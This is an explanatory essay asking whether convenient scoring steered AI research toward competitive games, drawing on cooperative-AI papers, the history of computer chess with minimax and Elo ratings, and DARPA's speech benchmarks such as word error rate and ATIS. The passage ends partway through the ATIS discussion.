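# How Convenient Benchmarks Steered AI Research Toward Competition Over Cooperation

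## The claim, and how a test can direct research

A benchmark is a fixed task with a scoring rule, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use benchmarks to compare systems. Some abilities are easier to benchmark than others. A chess program wins, draws or loses, a computer can record the result at almost no cost, and two laboratories that have never been in contact will agree about what happened. It is much harder to score how good a partner a program is in a negotiation. The two cases differ in evaluation convenience, which is how cheaply, automatically and unambiguously someone can score a task, and how well the scores compare across research groups.

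Several researchers have argued that AI research leaned too far towards competition. At least one has suggested that the field built systems that beat opponents partly because winning is easy to measure, and put too little work into systems that cooperate or behave safely.

### Who makes the claim

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis at University College London (Baumann, 2022), explicitly links scoring to competition. Baumann observes that most of the headline results on AI systems that learn alongside other agents have come from two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. He offers four possible reasons, without ranking or testing them. Zero-sum games are dramatic, with a clear winner and loser. They are easy to benchmark, since researchers need only check whether the AI beat its opponent. They supply a natural curriculum, because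 a learner can move on to stronger opponents as it improves. And they are simpler to analyse than games in which the players' interests partly agree.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) emphasizes the last of these reasons. The paper proposed cooperation as a research field in its own right, and it regards two-player zero-sum games as a productive place for early work because they are unusually tractable. A computer can efficiently find an optimal strategy, and that strategy guarantees its result against any opponent. The paper suggests that this tractability may explain why such games received so much attention. Baumann's point about benchmarks is different because it concerns how easily games can be scored, and a game that is easy to score can be very hard to solve.

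The wider complaint is older than either work. *Cooperating with Machines* (2017), which tested a learning algorithm with human partners in repeated games, already noted that the major milestones since Alan Turing's day had been about defeating humans in zero-sum encounters. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) extends the complaint to tests with no opponent, where success means outscoring people at a task they already do. Such tests produce clear scores but give little credit to a system that asks a clarifying question, admits uncertainty or helps its user to learn. The same paper cites 2021 work by Bansal and colleagues in which making a model more accurate on its own could make the human and the model perform worse together, because people struggle to predict the behaviour of a very complex model. Accuracy was a proxy measure, an easily scored quantity that stands in for the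 property of real interest, which here was how well the human and the model performed together.

### Three kinds of game

Game theory sorts situations by how far the players' interests agree. In the tables below, one player picks a row and the other picks a column at the same time. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

Matching Pennies is a zero-sum game. The row player wins if the two coins match and the column player wins if they differ.

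| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

In a common-interest game, all players gain or lose together. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road do not care which side they use as long as their choices are compatible. They need to coordinate, and neither has any reason to mislead the other.

| | Keep left | Keep right |
|---|---|---|
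| **Keep left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Keep right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, shown here with Baumann's numbers.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, yet each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Baumann separates two motives for defecting: greed, the extra point from exploiting a cooperator (4 instead of 3), and fear, the point saved by not being exploited (1 instead of 0). Other mixed-motive games contain only one of these motives, such as greed in Chicken or fear in Stag Hunt.

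Dafoe and colleagues classify games by the direction of the players' payoffs. In pure conflict, whatever raises one player's payoff lowers the other's. *VS-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for models that process both images and text, instead calls a game mixed-motive if in some situation the players' rewards differ and do not add up to zero. Read literally, this would make chess mixed-motive whenever the winner gets one point and the loser none, since the total is then one. Direction matters rather than the total, because adding a constant to a player's payoffs doesn't change how that player should act.

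### How much of the space is pure conflict

Pure conflict makes up a small share of the possible games. Suppose two players have two choices each, which gives four outcomes, and neither player is indifferent between any of them. Each player can rank the outcomes in 4! = 24 ways, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings. Many of these are the same game with the labels changed. Swapping the rows, the columns or both produces four versions of every game, so dividing 576 by 4 leaves 144 distinct games. Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023) set out this derivation in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* and note that the number falls to 78 if one also ignores which player is which. Goforth and Robinson arranged the 144 games in a twelve-by-twelve grid in which neighbouring games have similar properties.

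Dafoe and colleagues use the grid to argue that the players have some common interest in the overwhelming majority of cases. In a game of pure conflict, the second player's ranking is the exact reverse of the first player's. Each of the 24 rankings has one reverse, so 24 of the 576 pairs are pure conflict, or 6 of the 144 games. The two rankings are identical in another 6 games, and the remaining 132 are mixed.

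However, this count gives every pair of rankings equal weight, and people's real dealings with each other are not a random sample of possible games. The 144 games also exclude any with ties, which leaves out Matching Pennies, the most familiar small zero-sum game. Dafoe and colleagues say they believe pure conflict is rare in the real world too, but the grid cannot establish that. Their better argument is that once a third player joins, at least two of the three will usually have something to gain by working together, if only against the other one.

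### What researchers study

Dafoe and colleagues tried to use citations to find out whether pure conflict, if rare among games, is also rare in research. They first used keywords, such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional", to sort papers about several interacting agents into common-interest, mixed-motive and conflicting-interest work. Then, for papers from economics, machine learning, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards) and multi-agent research, they calculated what share of each field's citations to multi-agent papers went to each group.

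| Field of the citing papers | Share of multi-agent citations going to conflicting-interest work |
|---|---|
| Machine learning and reinforcement learning | about 10–15% |
| Other multi-agent research | 4% |
| Economics | 2% |

The difference is a factor of 2.5 to 7.5, and it would take a good deal of misclassification to remove it. Misclassification is likely, though, because a paper may mention chess only to illustrate a search method, and a paper about robots that share a task may contain none of the keywords. Citations are also ambiguous, since someone who cites a famous Go program may care only about its learning method. So the analysis is decent evidence that machine-learning researchers paid relatively more attention to conflict than researchers in neighbouring fields did. It is not evidence about the cause, since convenient scoring and tractable mathematics would both produce this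 pattern. Nor does it show that conflict dominated, because at least 85% of even the machine-learning citations went to papers that the keywords did not mark as conflicting-interest.

Baumann's own review of the literature supports this, reporting that most work on multi-agent reinforcement learning concerns fully cooperative settings, in which the agents share a goal. This is compatible with the remark about headline results, but it means the field as a whole did not ignore cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues also saw multi-agent learning turning towards common-interest games by 2020, with some growth in mixed-motive work.

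Nobody appears to have repeated the citation count since. The closest work is a student's class project on the forum LessWrong. *survey of multi agent llm evaluations* collected 32 papers that test groups of language-model agents. Of these, 26 measured coordination failures between agents with identical objectives, roughly half measured conflict between agents with mixed objectives, and 5 measured collusion (a paper could count more than once). One person sorted all the papers, after a language model had screened the first 500 search results. The survey also has no separate category for pure conflict, so its figures can't be compared with those from 2020. They do suggest that recent tests of groups of language-model agents usually give the agents shared goals.

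The gap now seems to be in mixed-motive benchmarks, which combine cooperation and competition. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), which introduces a set of such environments, describes earlier benchmarks as either fully cooperative or strictly competitive and doesn't single out either kind for blame. Both kinds have clean theory behind them. A cooperative problem reduces to finding the best joint plan, and a competitive one to minimax analysis, which means choosing the move whose worst outcome is least bad. Of Baumann's four reasons, a taste for drama would explain only why researchers like competitive benchmarks. Tractable theory explains why they like both kinds, and so does convenient scoring, because a team's shared score is as easy to record as a win.

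Language-model research complicates the picture further. According to *TMGBench* (2024), which tests models on all 144 games, earlier studies of strategic reasoning relied on a few famous examples such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different activities. Researchers did choose familiar games that were easy to use, but all three of these are mixed-motive games, not zero-sum ones.

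### From a cheap score to a research field

The supposed mechanism starts when someone publishes a task that a computer can score easily. Every group then runs the same task under the same conditions, so a difference in scores reflects a difference between the systems. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025) treats this as the central principle of benchmarking. Reviewers and funders can recognise a higher score without studying the system behind it, so higher scores lead to publications and grants, which attract more groups. With more people working on the task, methods for it improve faster than methods for other tasks. The task then comes to look like the place where progress happens, which gives the next group a stronger reason to join.

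There is some evidence for each link. On publication, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of published criticisms, reports that the research community expects results on the dominant benchmarks even where a more specialised test would suit the work better. A benchmark may become dominant by accident, when its designers release it with a model that happens to become popular. On entrants, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) gives the example of FERET, a face-recognition challenge that ran from 1993 to 1998. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology spent more than $6.5 million on it to draw researchers to a technology that the Department of Defense wanted. On methods, the same paper argues that chess led AI researchers of the 1960s to concentrate on deep tree search and minimax, the techniques that did most to improve play. *The Benchmark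 Lottery* (2021) also found that the choice of tasks within a larger suite strongly affects which algorithm ranks first.

All of this concerns competition between research groups, which is separate from competition between AI systems. Chess programs play against each other, but the face-recognition programs entered in FERET had no opponents, even though their developers were rivals. In RoboCup, an annual robot football contest, the research groups and their teams compete, while the robots within a team have to cooperate. A ranking of programs for a purely cooperative game would make research groups compete just as much as a chess tournament does. Evidence that groups chase scores is therefore not enough to conclude that they build competitive systems.

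The argument also needs the premise that competitive tasks are easier to score than cooperative ones. This looks doubtful for common-interest games, where the players share a single score, but it is much more plausible for mixed-motive games, as the Prisoner's Dilemma shows. A program that defects against a cooperator gets 4 points, and the pair get 4 in total. Two cooperators get 3 points each, or 6 in total. Ranking programs by their own points therefore puts the defector first, while ranking them by joint points puts it behind the cooperators. The partner matters too. Against a partner that always defects, a program can defect and get 1 point, or it can cooperate, which raises the joint total from 2 to 4 but leaves the program with nothing. It is hard to say which choice deserves the higher score.

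Baumann raises a related difficulty about fairness. When two parties can divide a gain in many ways, one standard solution picks the division that maximises the product of their gains, and another gives each the same proportion of the most it could have gained. These can lead to different divisions, and reasonable people disagree about which is fair. Unlike someone scoring a chess game, the designer of a bargaining test therefore has to choose a standard of fairness, which other groups may not accept.

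### Other explanations

If researchers crowd into a zero-sum game, convenient scoring is one possible reason. If it is the reason, their attention should shift when scoring becomes easier or harder and little else changes. More researchers should take up a cooperative task once it has an easy, widely accepted score, and few should work on a competitive task that lacks one.

If prestige rather than convenience drove the choice of games, researchers would favour games with a large following and human champions, and pass over obscure games that are just as easy to score. They would also lose interest in a game soon after its champion lost, even though it was no harder to score than before.

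Competitive games with three or more players can help separate the influence of easy scoring from that of tractable theory. The winner is still easy to identify, but the guarantees that hold for two players no longer apply. Marris and colleagues point out that there is no definitive account of what it means to solve such a game. If researchers avoided many-player games for that reason, tractable theory influenced their choice. If they had readily moved on to these games, scoring or fame would be the better explanation.

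The natural curriculum makes systems easier to train. This is easily mistaken for making them easier to score, because the same opponent can serve both purposes. The curriculum matters only for systems that learn by playing, so it cannot explain any preference for zero-sum games among people who programmed their systems by hand.

Dates and documents should show a funder's aims. If a sponsor first wanted a technology and then commissioned a test to advance it, as with FERET, research should decline when the funding ends, even if the test remains available. FERET is therefore good evidence that a benchmark can attract researchers, but not that the topic was chosen for its convenience.

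If commercial value directs research, companies should be willing to pay for inconvenient tests. Burden and colleagues describe companies that deploy AI as concerned with commercial viability, customer satisfaction and competitive advantage. Such companies would fund slow, expensive trials with human users when a product depended on them, and would neglect a cheap benchmark that no product depended on. They would also build the cooperative abilities that customers pay for, however hard those were to score. Several of these causes will often be present together, so the most useful cases are those in which one changed while the others stayed roughly the same.

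## Chess: a game that came with a rating system

Chess is an early and well-documented case. Ensmenger (2011), a historian of computing, argues in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that researchers who used chess to measure intelligence concentrated on one technique, deep search through a tree of possible moves, and neglected ideas with wider uses. *Drosophila* is the fruit fly that geneticists adopted as their standard laboratory animal in the early twentieth century. Flies were easy to keep, and their popularity drew geneticists towards the inheritance of traits and away from embryology. Ensmenger thinks chess had a similar effect on AI.

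The comparison of chess to *Drosophila*, the fruit fly used in genetics research, goes back to Alexander Kronrod, a Soviet mathematician whose institute played a year-long chess match by telegraph against a Stanford program. Chess games were easy to score, but having a computer play one in the 1960s was expensive. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in *Chess as the Drosophila of AI* (1990) that Kronrod may have used the comparison to answer physicists who complained about the computer time the match took up. According to Ensmenger, Kronrod eventually lost the directorship because of such complaints.

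### Shannon's reasons

The mathematician Claude Shannon wrote the first article on programming a computer to play chess, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He admitted that the problem might have no practical importance, but hoped that solving it would help with problems that did, such as routing telephone calls, translating languages and making military decisions.

Shannon gave four reasons for starting with chess. The permitted moves and the goal, checkmate, are sharply defined. The game is neither trivial nor too difficult for a satisfactory solution. People generally believe that skilful play requires thinking, so a good program would force them either to accept that machines can think or to narrow their definition of thinking. A board of separate squares also suits a digital computer. Only the clear goal has much to do with scoring, and Shannon did not mention ratings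 or tournaments. His third reason relied on what chess stood for, so the game's prestige was part of the case from the start.

Shannon estimated that a typical chess game allows about 10^120 possible continuations, and that a machine checking one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A program therefore has to stop searching at some point and estimate who is ahead. Shannon's rough formula counted 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for weak pawns and the number of available moves.

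Shannon then described two kinds of program. A Type A program examines every line of play to a fixed depth, which people later called brute force. A Type B program selects the moves that look worth exploring and follows forcing lines, such as checks and captures, until the position settles. Shannon expected Type A programs to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side meant examining about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move even at a million positions a second, a speed Shannon considered very optimistic. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had studied a chess master who looked at only 44 positions before choosing a move.

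### How minimax search works

Both kinds of program can choose a move by minimax. Suppose White has three possible moves, and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the nine resulting positions, and positive scores are good for White. The worst score in each row below matches Shannon's diagram, and the other scores are made up for illustration.

| White's move | Black's first reply | Black's second reply | Black's third reply | Worst result for White |
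|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | +1 | +4 | +2 | +1 |
| **B** | −7 | +9 | 0 | −7 |
| **C** | −6 | +3 | +5 | −6 |

Black will pick the lowest number in whichever row White chooses, so White should play A, which guarantees at least +1. Move B could lead to +9, the best position in the table, but Black would answer with the reply worth −7. To look further ahead, the program builds a bigger tree, scores the positions at the far end and works backwards, taking the lowest number on Black's turns and the highest on White's.

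A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer with less work. After scoring A at +1, the program turns to B and finds that the first reply gives −7. B is now worth −7 at most, so the program can skip the other two replies. The same happens with C, and the program scores five positions instead of nine. The saving depends on looking at strong replies early. According to the Computer History Museum, pruning cuts the choices per turn from 38 to about 6, and sometimes to 3. At 6 choices per turn, a program that looks four turns ahead examines about 1,300 positions instead of 2.1 million.

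Alpha-beta skips only moves that cannot change the search's result. Type B selection is riskier because it drops moves that look poor, some of which turn out to be excellent.

### What chess players had already built

Chess players had already built much of what researchers needed to test a chess program. Ensmenger describes a standard notation in which "Be5" means a bishop moves to e5. Players had used such notation to record a huge number of games, openings and endgame puzzles, and programmers could check a modified program against these records. The point values of the pieces came from chess teaching. Correspondence players were already used to opponents they could not see. Tournaments had procedures for settling disputes, which computer scientists copied when they began to hold their own tournaments.

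Chess also had numerical ratings. The US Chess Federation adopted the system of the physicist Arpad Elo in the 1960s, replacing an earlier one. An Elo rating predicts results between two players. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, and a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, then in the form now in common use A's expected score per game is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

If A's rating is 200 points higher, the exponent is −0.5, and A's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.316), or about 0.76. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5.

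After a set of games, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual score and the expected one. Suppose a program rated 1,600 plays ten games against opponents rated 1,800. Its expected total is 2.4 points. If it scores 4, and the rules award 20 rating points for each point above expectation, its rating rises by 32. Its developers can compare that rating with the world champion's to see roughly how far behind the program is, without the two ever playing.

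Chess ratings made progress unusually easy to see. Coles observed in *Computer Chess* (1994), an article in AI Expert, that the best programs had gained about 40 rating points a year and the best humans about 2. At those rates, the best programs would overtake the best humans in 1997, though Coles thought faster hardware might bring the date forward to 1994. A computer did beat the world champion in 1997. Coles also noted that speech, language, robotics and common-sense reasoning had no such ready-made scale.

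Shannon's article and the first working chess programs came before the federation adopted Elo's system, so the system cannot explain why researchers first chose chess. It better explains why they stayed with the game. Ensmenger argues that AI researchers of the late 1960s and 1970s badly needed visible successes, and that chess programmers could point to better results almost every year. Researchers working on language or deductive reasoning had nothing comparable to show.

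### How a method won

A rating depends only on results, so a program that wins by searching quickly gets the same credit as one that wins by understanding the position. Ensmenger argues that tournaments therefore favoured Type A programs. They were simple to write, tolerated programming errors, and improved when run on faster computers. According to Ensmenger, researchers almost completely abandoned Type B after the program Chess 4.0 won the first championships of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in the early 1970s.

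The Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)* records that a Type B, or selective search, program won in 1970, 1971 and 1972. Larry Atkin, David Slate and, at first, Keith Gorlen wrote it at Northwestern University. Slate and Atkin gave up selective search while that program was still unbeaten, and rewrote it as Chess 4.0, a Type A program, which won in 1973. They later explained that they expected the old program's luck to run out, that its code had become a mess, that they had grown dissatisfied with how it picked moves, and that they wanted something new to test at the next event.

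These early tournaments could not have shown which method was better. Wall (2020), in *CHESS x.x Chess Program*, lists 6, 8, 8 and 12 entrants for the first four years, and each winner played only three or four games. Ignoring draws, a program no better than its opponents has a one in eight chance of winning three games in a row. Luck is a much less likely explanation for a run of titles, but the same two programmers won with both methods, so the titles may be due more to them than to brute force. At the first world championship in 1974, Chess 4.0 also lost to Chaos, which by 1980 was one of the few selective programs left.

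At the 1980 world championship, Chaos tied for first place with Belle, a machine with purpose-built chess hardware, and Belle won the playoff convincingly. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) treats this as perhaps the best evidence up to then for the value of deeper search. Belle's special hardware kept the playoff from being a clean comparison of methods, but brute force was attractive precisely because it could turn better hardware into wins. According to Coles, looking one turn further ahead could add as much as 250 rating points, falling to about 100 for programs above master level.

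In 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. Ensmenger thinks the prize reinforced the narrow focus on defeating people. The money itself probably mattered little by the end. Coles reports that Murray Campbell, who worked on IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, put its development cost at roughly $1 million, and Ensmenger says IBM spent millions.

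Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. It had 480 custom chips and could evaluate 200 million positions a second, 200 times the rate that Shannon had called very optimistic. The Computer History Museum describes its software techniques as mostly those of twenty years earlier. IBM dismantled the machine after the match. As Ensmenger notes, it had played too few games to earn an Elo rating, so the greatest success in computer chess was never rated on the scale that had guided the field.

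### Racing fruit flies

McCarthy helped start computer chess and was unhappy with how it turned out. *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), a book review published a month after Deep Blue's victory, compared chess programmers to geneticists who had spent the century breeding flies for racing. There would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

Human players ignore most of the available moves, and they recognise that a move which failed in one position will fail in a similar one. McCarthy complained that programmers had abandoned both abilities because raw computing power won more games. People also divide the board into regions, think about each separately and then consider how the regions affect each other, and McCarthy said programmers had never learned to give programs this ability. A person could play almost as well on a board four times as wide, but the programs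 of the day could not have searched it deeply. Deep Blue was not a pure Type A program, though, because it did some selective pruning deep in the tree, as McCarthy noted in a footnote.

Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote the draughts program Chinook, had said much the same in a panel discussion, *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991). Because faster programs won more games, programmers worked on making a move generator 10% faster rather than on programs that could learn. Schaeffer called most of this engineering rather than science. He also predicted that conventional methods would not beat the world champion for a long time, but they did so six years later. The critics were wrong about how far brute force could go, but this does not undermine their complaint about how little researchers learned from it.

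McCarthy wanted to keep competition. He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second per move on identical machines, so that better ideas would decide the winner. If that would have worked, the problem was that the scoring rule did not account for computing power, not that programs played against an opponent. A cooperative test with the same omission could have rewarded brute force too.

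Others defended the record. At the same 1991 panel, Tony Marsland, a computer chess researcher, called two decades of championships a long series of experiments that showed which methods worked, and suggested testing theorem provers and translation programs in a similar way. David Wilkins, an AI researcher who had worked on chess, pointed out that in language research, unlike in chess, it could be hard to tell whether the latest thesis improved on earlier work.

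A 1998 panel discussed whether research on games had been useful, and *AI Game-Playing Techniques* (Nau, 1999) summarises its answers. Early work on alpha-beta helped found the theory of heuristic search, which uses rules of thumb to decide where to look first and has applications across AI. Storage and retrieval algorithms from the checkers program Chinook were used in DNA sequencing. Learning methods from a backgammon program inspired work on space shuttle scheduling and lift control, and planning methods from a bridge program helped plan manufacturing. A majority of the panel thought games had been useful, but also that several of the best ideas had little to do with minimax. Most of these examples come from games other than chess, so they are better evidence for the value of games research in general than for the value of chess research.

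Chess had some later influence on AI. BCS's *Chess engines and the evolution of AI systems* credits chess programmers with refining techniques such as storing analysed positions so that the program need not analyse them again. Kasparov cites AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, as proof that the game still works as a laboratory. This weakens Ensmenger's remark, made before AlphaZero existed, that computer chess had no later role comparable to the fruit fly's in population genetics.

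### Prestige, hobbyists and the Cold War

Ensmenger attributes the success of chess to more than measurement. Chess was a prestigious game that people associated with genius. Turing and Shannon were keen amateur players, and computer companies looked for chess players when they hired programmers. Minimax was also compact enough for home computers. One program, Microchess, fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory, and its versions for home computers sold more than 50,000 copies, which helped build a community of hobbyists who shared code. Matches between American and Soviet programs also had the drama of the Cold War.

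Ease of scoring can't be the main reason researchers preferred chess to draughts, Nim and Go, because all four games have clear rules and clear winners. Chess's fame is a better explanation, especially in the case of Go, which few people outside Asia played. Chess ratings may also have helped, but Ensmenger mainly contrasts them with the lack of clear measures elsewhere in AI. Convenient scoring probably did give chess an advantage over machine translation, which had obvious practical value but no agreed score.

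Chess is weaker evidence for the supposed link between easy scoring and an influx of money and people. Wilkins remarked on the lack of funding for chess. McCarthy recalled a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, who asked that a student's dissertation on chess not acknowledge the agency's support. Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat the best player within ten years. He later said the prediction failed because too few AI researchers had worked on the problem. This was a convenient excuse, but it agrees with the other testimony.

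Britain may have been different. *A Checkered Past* (2019), a master's thesis on game-playing programs in the UK, argues that governments invested heavily in scientists who worked on chess and draughts because they hoped for military benefits. Like Ensmenger, it argues that the focus on games harmed AI, but it gives more credit to the inventions that this focus produced, including early machine learning. A clear measure can also do damage when programs fall short of it. According to the thesis, the mathematician James Lighthill's 1973 review of British AI research prominently criticized chess programs for failing to live up to their promise, and large funding cuts followed.

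No historian appears to have disputed Ensmenger's main argument directly. *The Triumph of "Stupidity"* (Heßler, 2017) treats Deep Blue's effect on AI research as controversial. Much of the disagreement depends on whether "AI" means the whole field or only the people who wrote chess programs. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* says that AI researchers increasingly lost interest in chess during the 1970s, as brute force took over and competition and commerce displaced science. Ratings were still as convenient as ever, and no computer had yet beaten a world champion, but neither convenience nor prestige was enough to keep these researchers once chess no longer seemed to teach them much about intelligence. Tournament scoring strongly influenced how people built chess programs, but it influenced the rest of AI much less.

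### From deep search to neglected cooperation

Ensmenger, McCarthy and Schaeffer say that chess programmers neglected learning, analogy, planning and the use of knowledge, all of which would help a player beat an opponent. The claim that chess displaced work on cooperation is a further inference, which none of them makes.

Minimax search gives each position a number that one player tries to raise and the other tries to lower. In a game where both players want the same outcome, a program could keep the search and have both players choose the highest number, but this only works if the partner arrives at the same plan. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, keeping left and keeping right are equally good, and neither driver can work out which side the other will choose by searching deeper. Chess programmers never face this problem, because minimax guarantees its result against any reply. This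 suggests that decades of work on chess taught researchers very little about partners.

The 1998 panel offers more support, observing that little was known about how to build good programs for video war games in which several agents must coordinate. But this could be because coordination is difficult. The panel also did not ignore coordination, since two of the four kinds of game it proposed for future research, war games and simulated robot football, required it.

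McCarthy's review also shows that cooperation can be convenient to score. McCarthy suggested tournaments in which human players use computers to check their ideas, and described this as collaboration between people and machines "rather than just competition". Organisers could still count wins and calculate ratings, but for a person and a computer playing together. The emphasis on computers that played alone must therefore have had a cause other than convenient scoring, and the obvious candidate is the appeal of a contest between human and machine.

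The inference also lacks direct evidence, since none of these accounts mentions a cooperative project that lost researchers or money to chess. If chess had been crowding out such work, some of it should have appeared when AI researchers turned away from the game. According to the Computer History Museum's account, many of them turned instead to expert systems, which stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules and involved no more cooperation between agents than chess programs did.

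## Speech and language: the common task framework and its shared tasks

Chess programmers could borrow the rating system used for human players, but researchers in speech recognition and machine translation had no agreed score. This made it hard to answer critics who thought the researchers were learning nothing. Their US government funding recovered in the 1980s, when one agency organised the research around shared tasks, in which many groups attempt the same problem on the same data with the same scoring. This practice, called the common task framework, uses public training data, hidden test data and an automatic score. The systems had no opponents, so this history shows how convenient scoring can affect research even when there is no game to win.

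### Pierce, Jelinek and Wayne

John Pierce was a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories who had supervised the team that developed the transistor. He chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. The report recommended basic research in computational linguistics instead. In 1969 he attacked speech recognition in a letter to an acoustics journal. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek, credits the report and the letter with halting most American research in machine translation and speech recognition.

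Pierce wrote in the letter, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." His more substantial complaint was that researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, so nobody learned anything the next project could use. He also argued that a machine could not transcribe speech in general unless it understood English about as well as a native speaker. According to Liberman, most companies and academics then either left the field or worked on very limited problems, such as recognising isolated words from a small vocabulary.

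Jelinek joined IBM in 1972 and worked on general dictation anyway. His group compared algorithms on fixed training and test sets, using a measure that a computer could calculate. The comparison showed whether a new algorithm made fewer errors than the old one, which answered Pierce's complaint without any theory of how language works. Researchers could already have counted misheard words in 1969, but they had not agreed to count them in the same way on the same recordings.

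Charles Wayne brought this method to DARPA, the military research agency, where he started a speech-recognition programme in 1986. His programme compared research groups, whereas Jelinek's group had compared algorithms within one laboratory. A conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011) describes the method as an attempt, at first, to guard against fraud. In *AI as a Sport*, a history of benchmarking, Orr and Kang (2024) argue that clear goals and measures seemed the only way to justify the funding. Many researchers disliked the constant testing, and Liberman recalls complaints that it was like going back to kindergarten.

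Liberman thinks the method worked for reasons its founders had not planned. Newcomers could join easily because the task and data were ready for them, and researchers shared goals and assumptions. Steady, measurable gains gave DARPA a reason to keep funding the work for decades, even though no hugely successful product had appeared. Many small improvements eventually made speech recognition and machine translation usable without any major breakthrough.

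### The March 1987 test

The programme's first benchmark test was less automatic and less secret than the later framework. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) describes how the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), chose recordings and sent them to two participants, Carnegie Mellon University and the company BBN. In the recordings, speakers read sentences from a task with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. The test used ten speakers with ten sentences each for systems meant to understand anyone, and four speakers with 25 sentences each for systems trained on a particular voice.

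The original plan was to use 1,200 sentences of each type. The participants and DARPA cut this to 100, partly because the computers of the time took so long to process them. For a live test, visitors also went to both laboratories and read 30 sentences aloud. The systems usually got through only three to five in half an hour and processed the rest later. Recorded speech was much more convenient, and it allowed every system to receive exactly the same input.

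Each laboratory could use its own scoring software if it followed common rules on details such as what counts as a word. "Hong Kong" was one word and "Bering Strait" was two. Laboratories were not to tune their systems on the test recordings, but they could reuse the recordings to compare methods. Pallett acknowledged that so much reuse amounted to training on the test. Both laboratories also had the full list of 2,200 sentences from which the test sentences came, and some of their grammars were adapted to that list, so only the recordings were new to the systems.

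### How to calculate word error rate

The standard score in speech recognition is the word error rate. A person writes down what the speaker said, and a program lines up the system's output with this transcript in the way that gives the fewest errors. The errors are substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I). If the transcript has N words, then

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose a traveller says the nine words "show me flights from Boston to Dallas on Tuesday", and the system transcribes them as "show me the flights from Austin to Dallas Tuesday". It has inserted "the", substituted "Austin" for "Boston" and deleted "on", so the word error rate is 3/9, or about 33%. A system that inserts enough extra words can score above 100%.

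In March 1987 the laboratories had to report the percentage of words their systems recognised correctly, but they could choose whether to report insertions at the word level. In the example, the system got seven of the nine words right, or 78%, and the extra "the" does not change that figure.

Word error rate is convenient because people usually agree about which words someone said, and a computer can then count the errors. But it gives every word the same weight. The traveller would hardly notice the missing "on", while "Austin" would produce a list of flights from the wrong city. Word error rate is therefore only a proxy for how useful the system is to the traveller.

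### The Air Travel Information System

In 1990, DARPA's researchers took on a harder task, the Air Travel Information System (ATIS), in which people asked a computer about flights in their own words. *Subject-Based Evaluation Measures for Interactive Spoken Language Systems*, a 1992 paper by Price, Hirschman and other participants in the DARPA programme, gives the programme's goal as interactive problem solving between people and computers. This is cooperative, close to a common-interest game, since the traveller wants a suitable flight and the system exists to help find one.

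Price (1990), in *Evaluation of Spoken Language Systems*, gives several reasons for choosing air travel. A real flight database already existed, many people understood the subject, and researchers could expand the task as their systems improved. These reasons have little to do with easy scoring. To collect speech, researchers had volunteers plan trips with what they believed was a computer, but one hidden person transcribed what they said and another looked up the answers.

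Convenience had more influence on what the researchers measured. Price wanted automatic scores because they eliminated bias and judges' fatigue, and because a computer could check far more data than a person. Participants had no accepted way of representing what a sentence means. According to *Multi-Site Data Collection and Evaluation in Spoken Language Understanding* (Hirschman, Bates and colleagues, 1993), they compared answers from the database instead because this was far easier than agreeing on a standard representation. Price admitted in 1990 that the common evaluation ignored all interactive aspects of the systems and any dialogue beyond one question and one response.

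Annotators sorted what the travellers said into three classes. The table uses figures from Hirschman and colleagues' 1993 paper.

| Class | Meaning | Share of 7,507 annotated training queries | Share of 1,002 test queries, November 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Can be understood on its own | 42.8% | 42.6% |
| **D** | Depends on something earlier in the conversation | 33.2% | 24.7% |
| **X** | Has no reference answer in the database | 24.0% | 32.7% |

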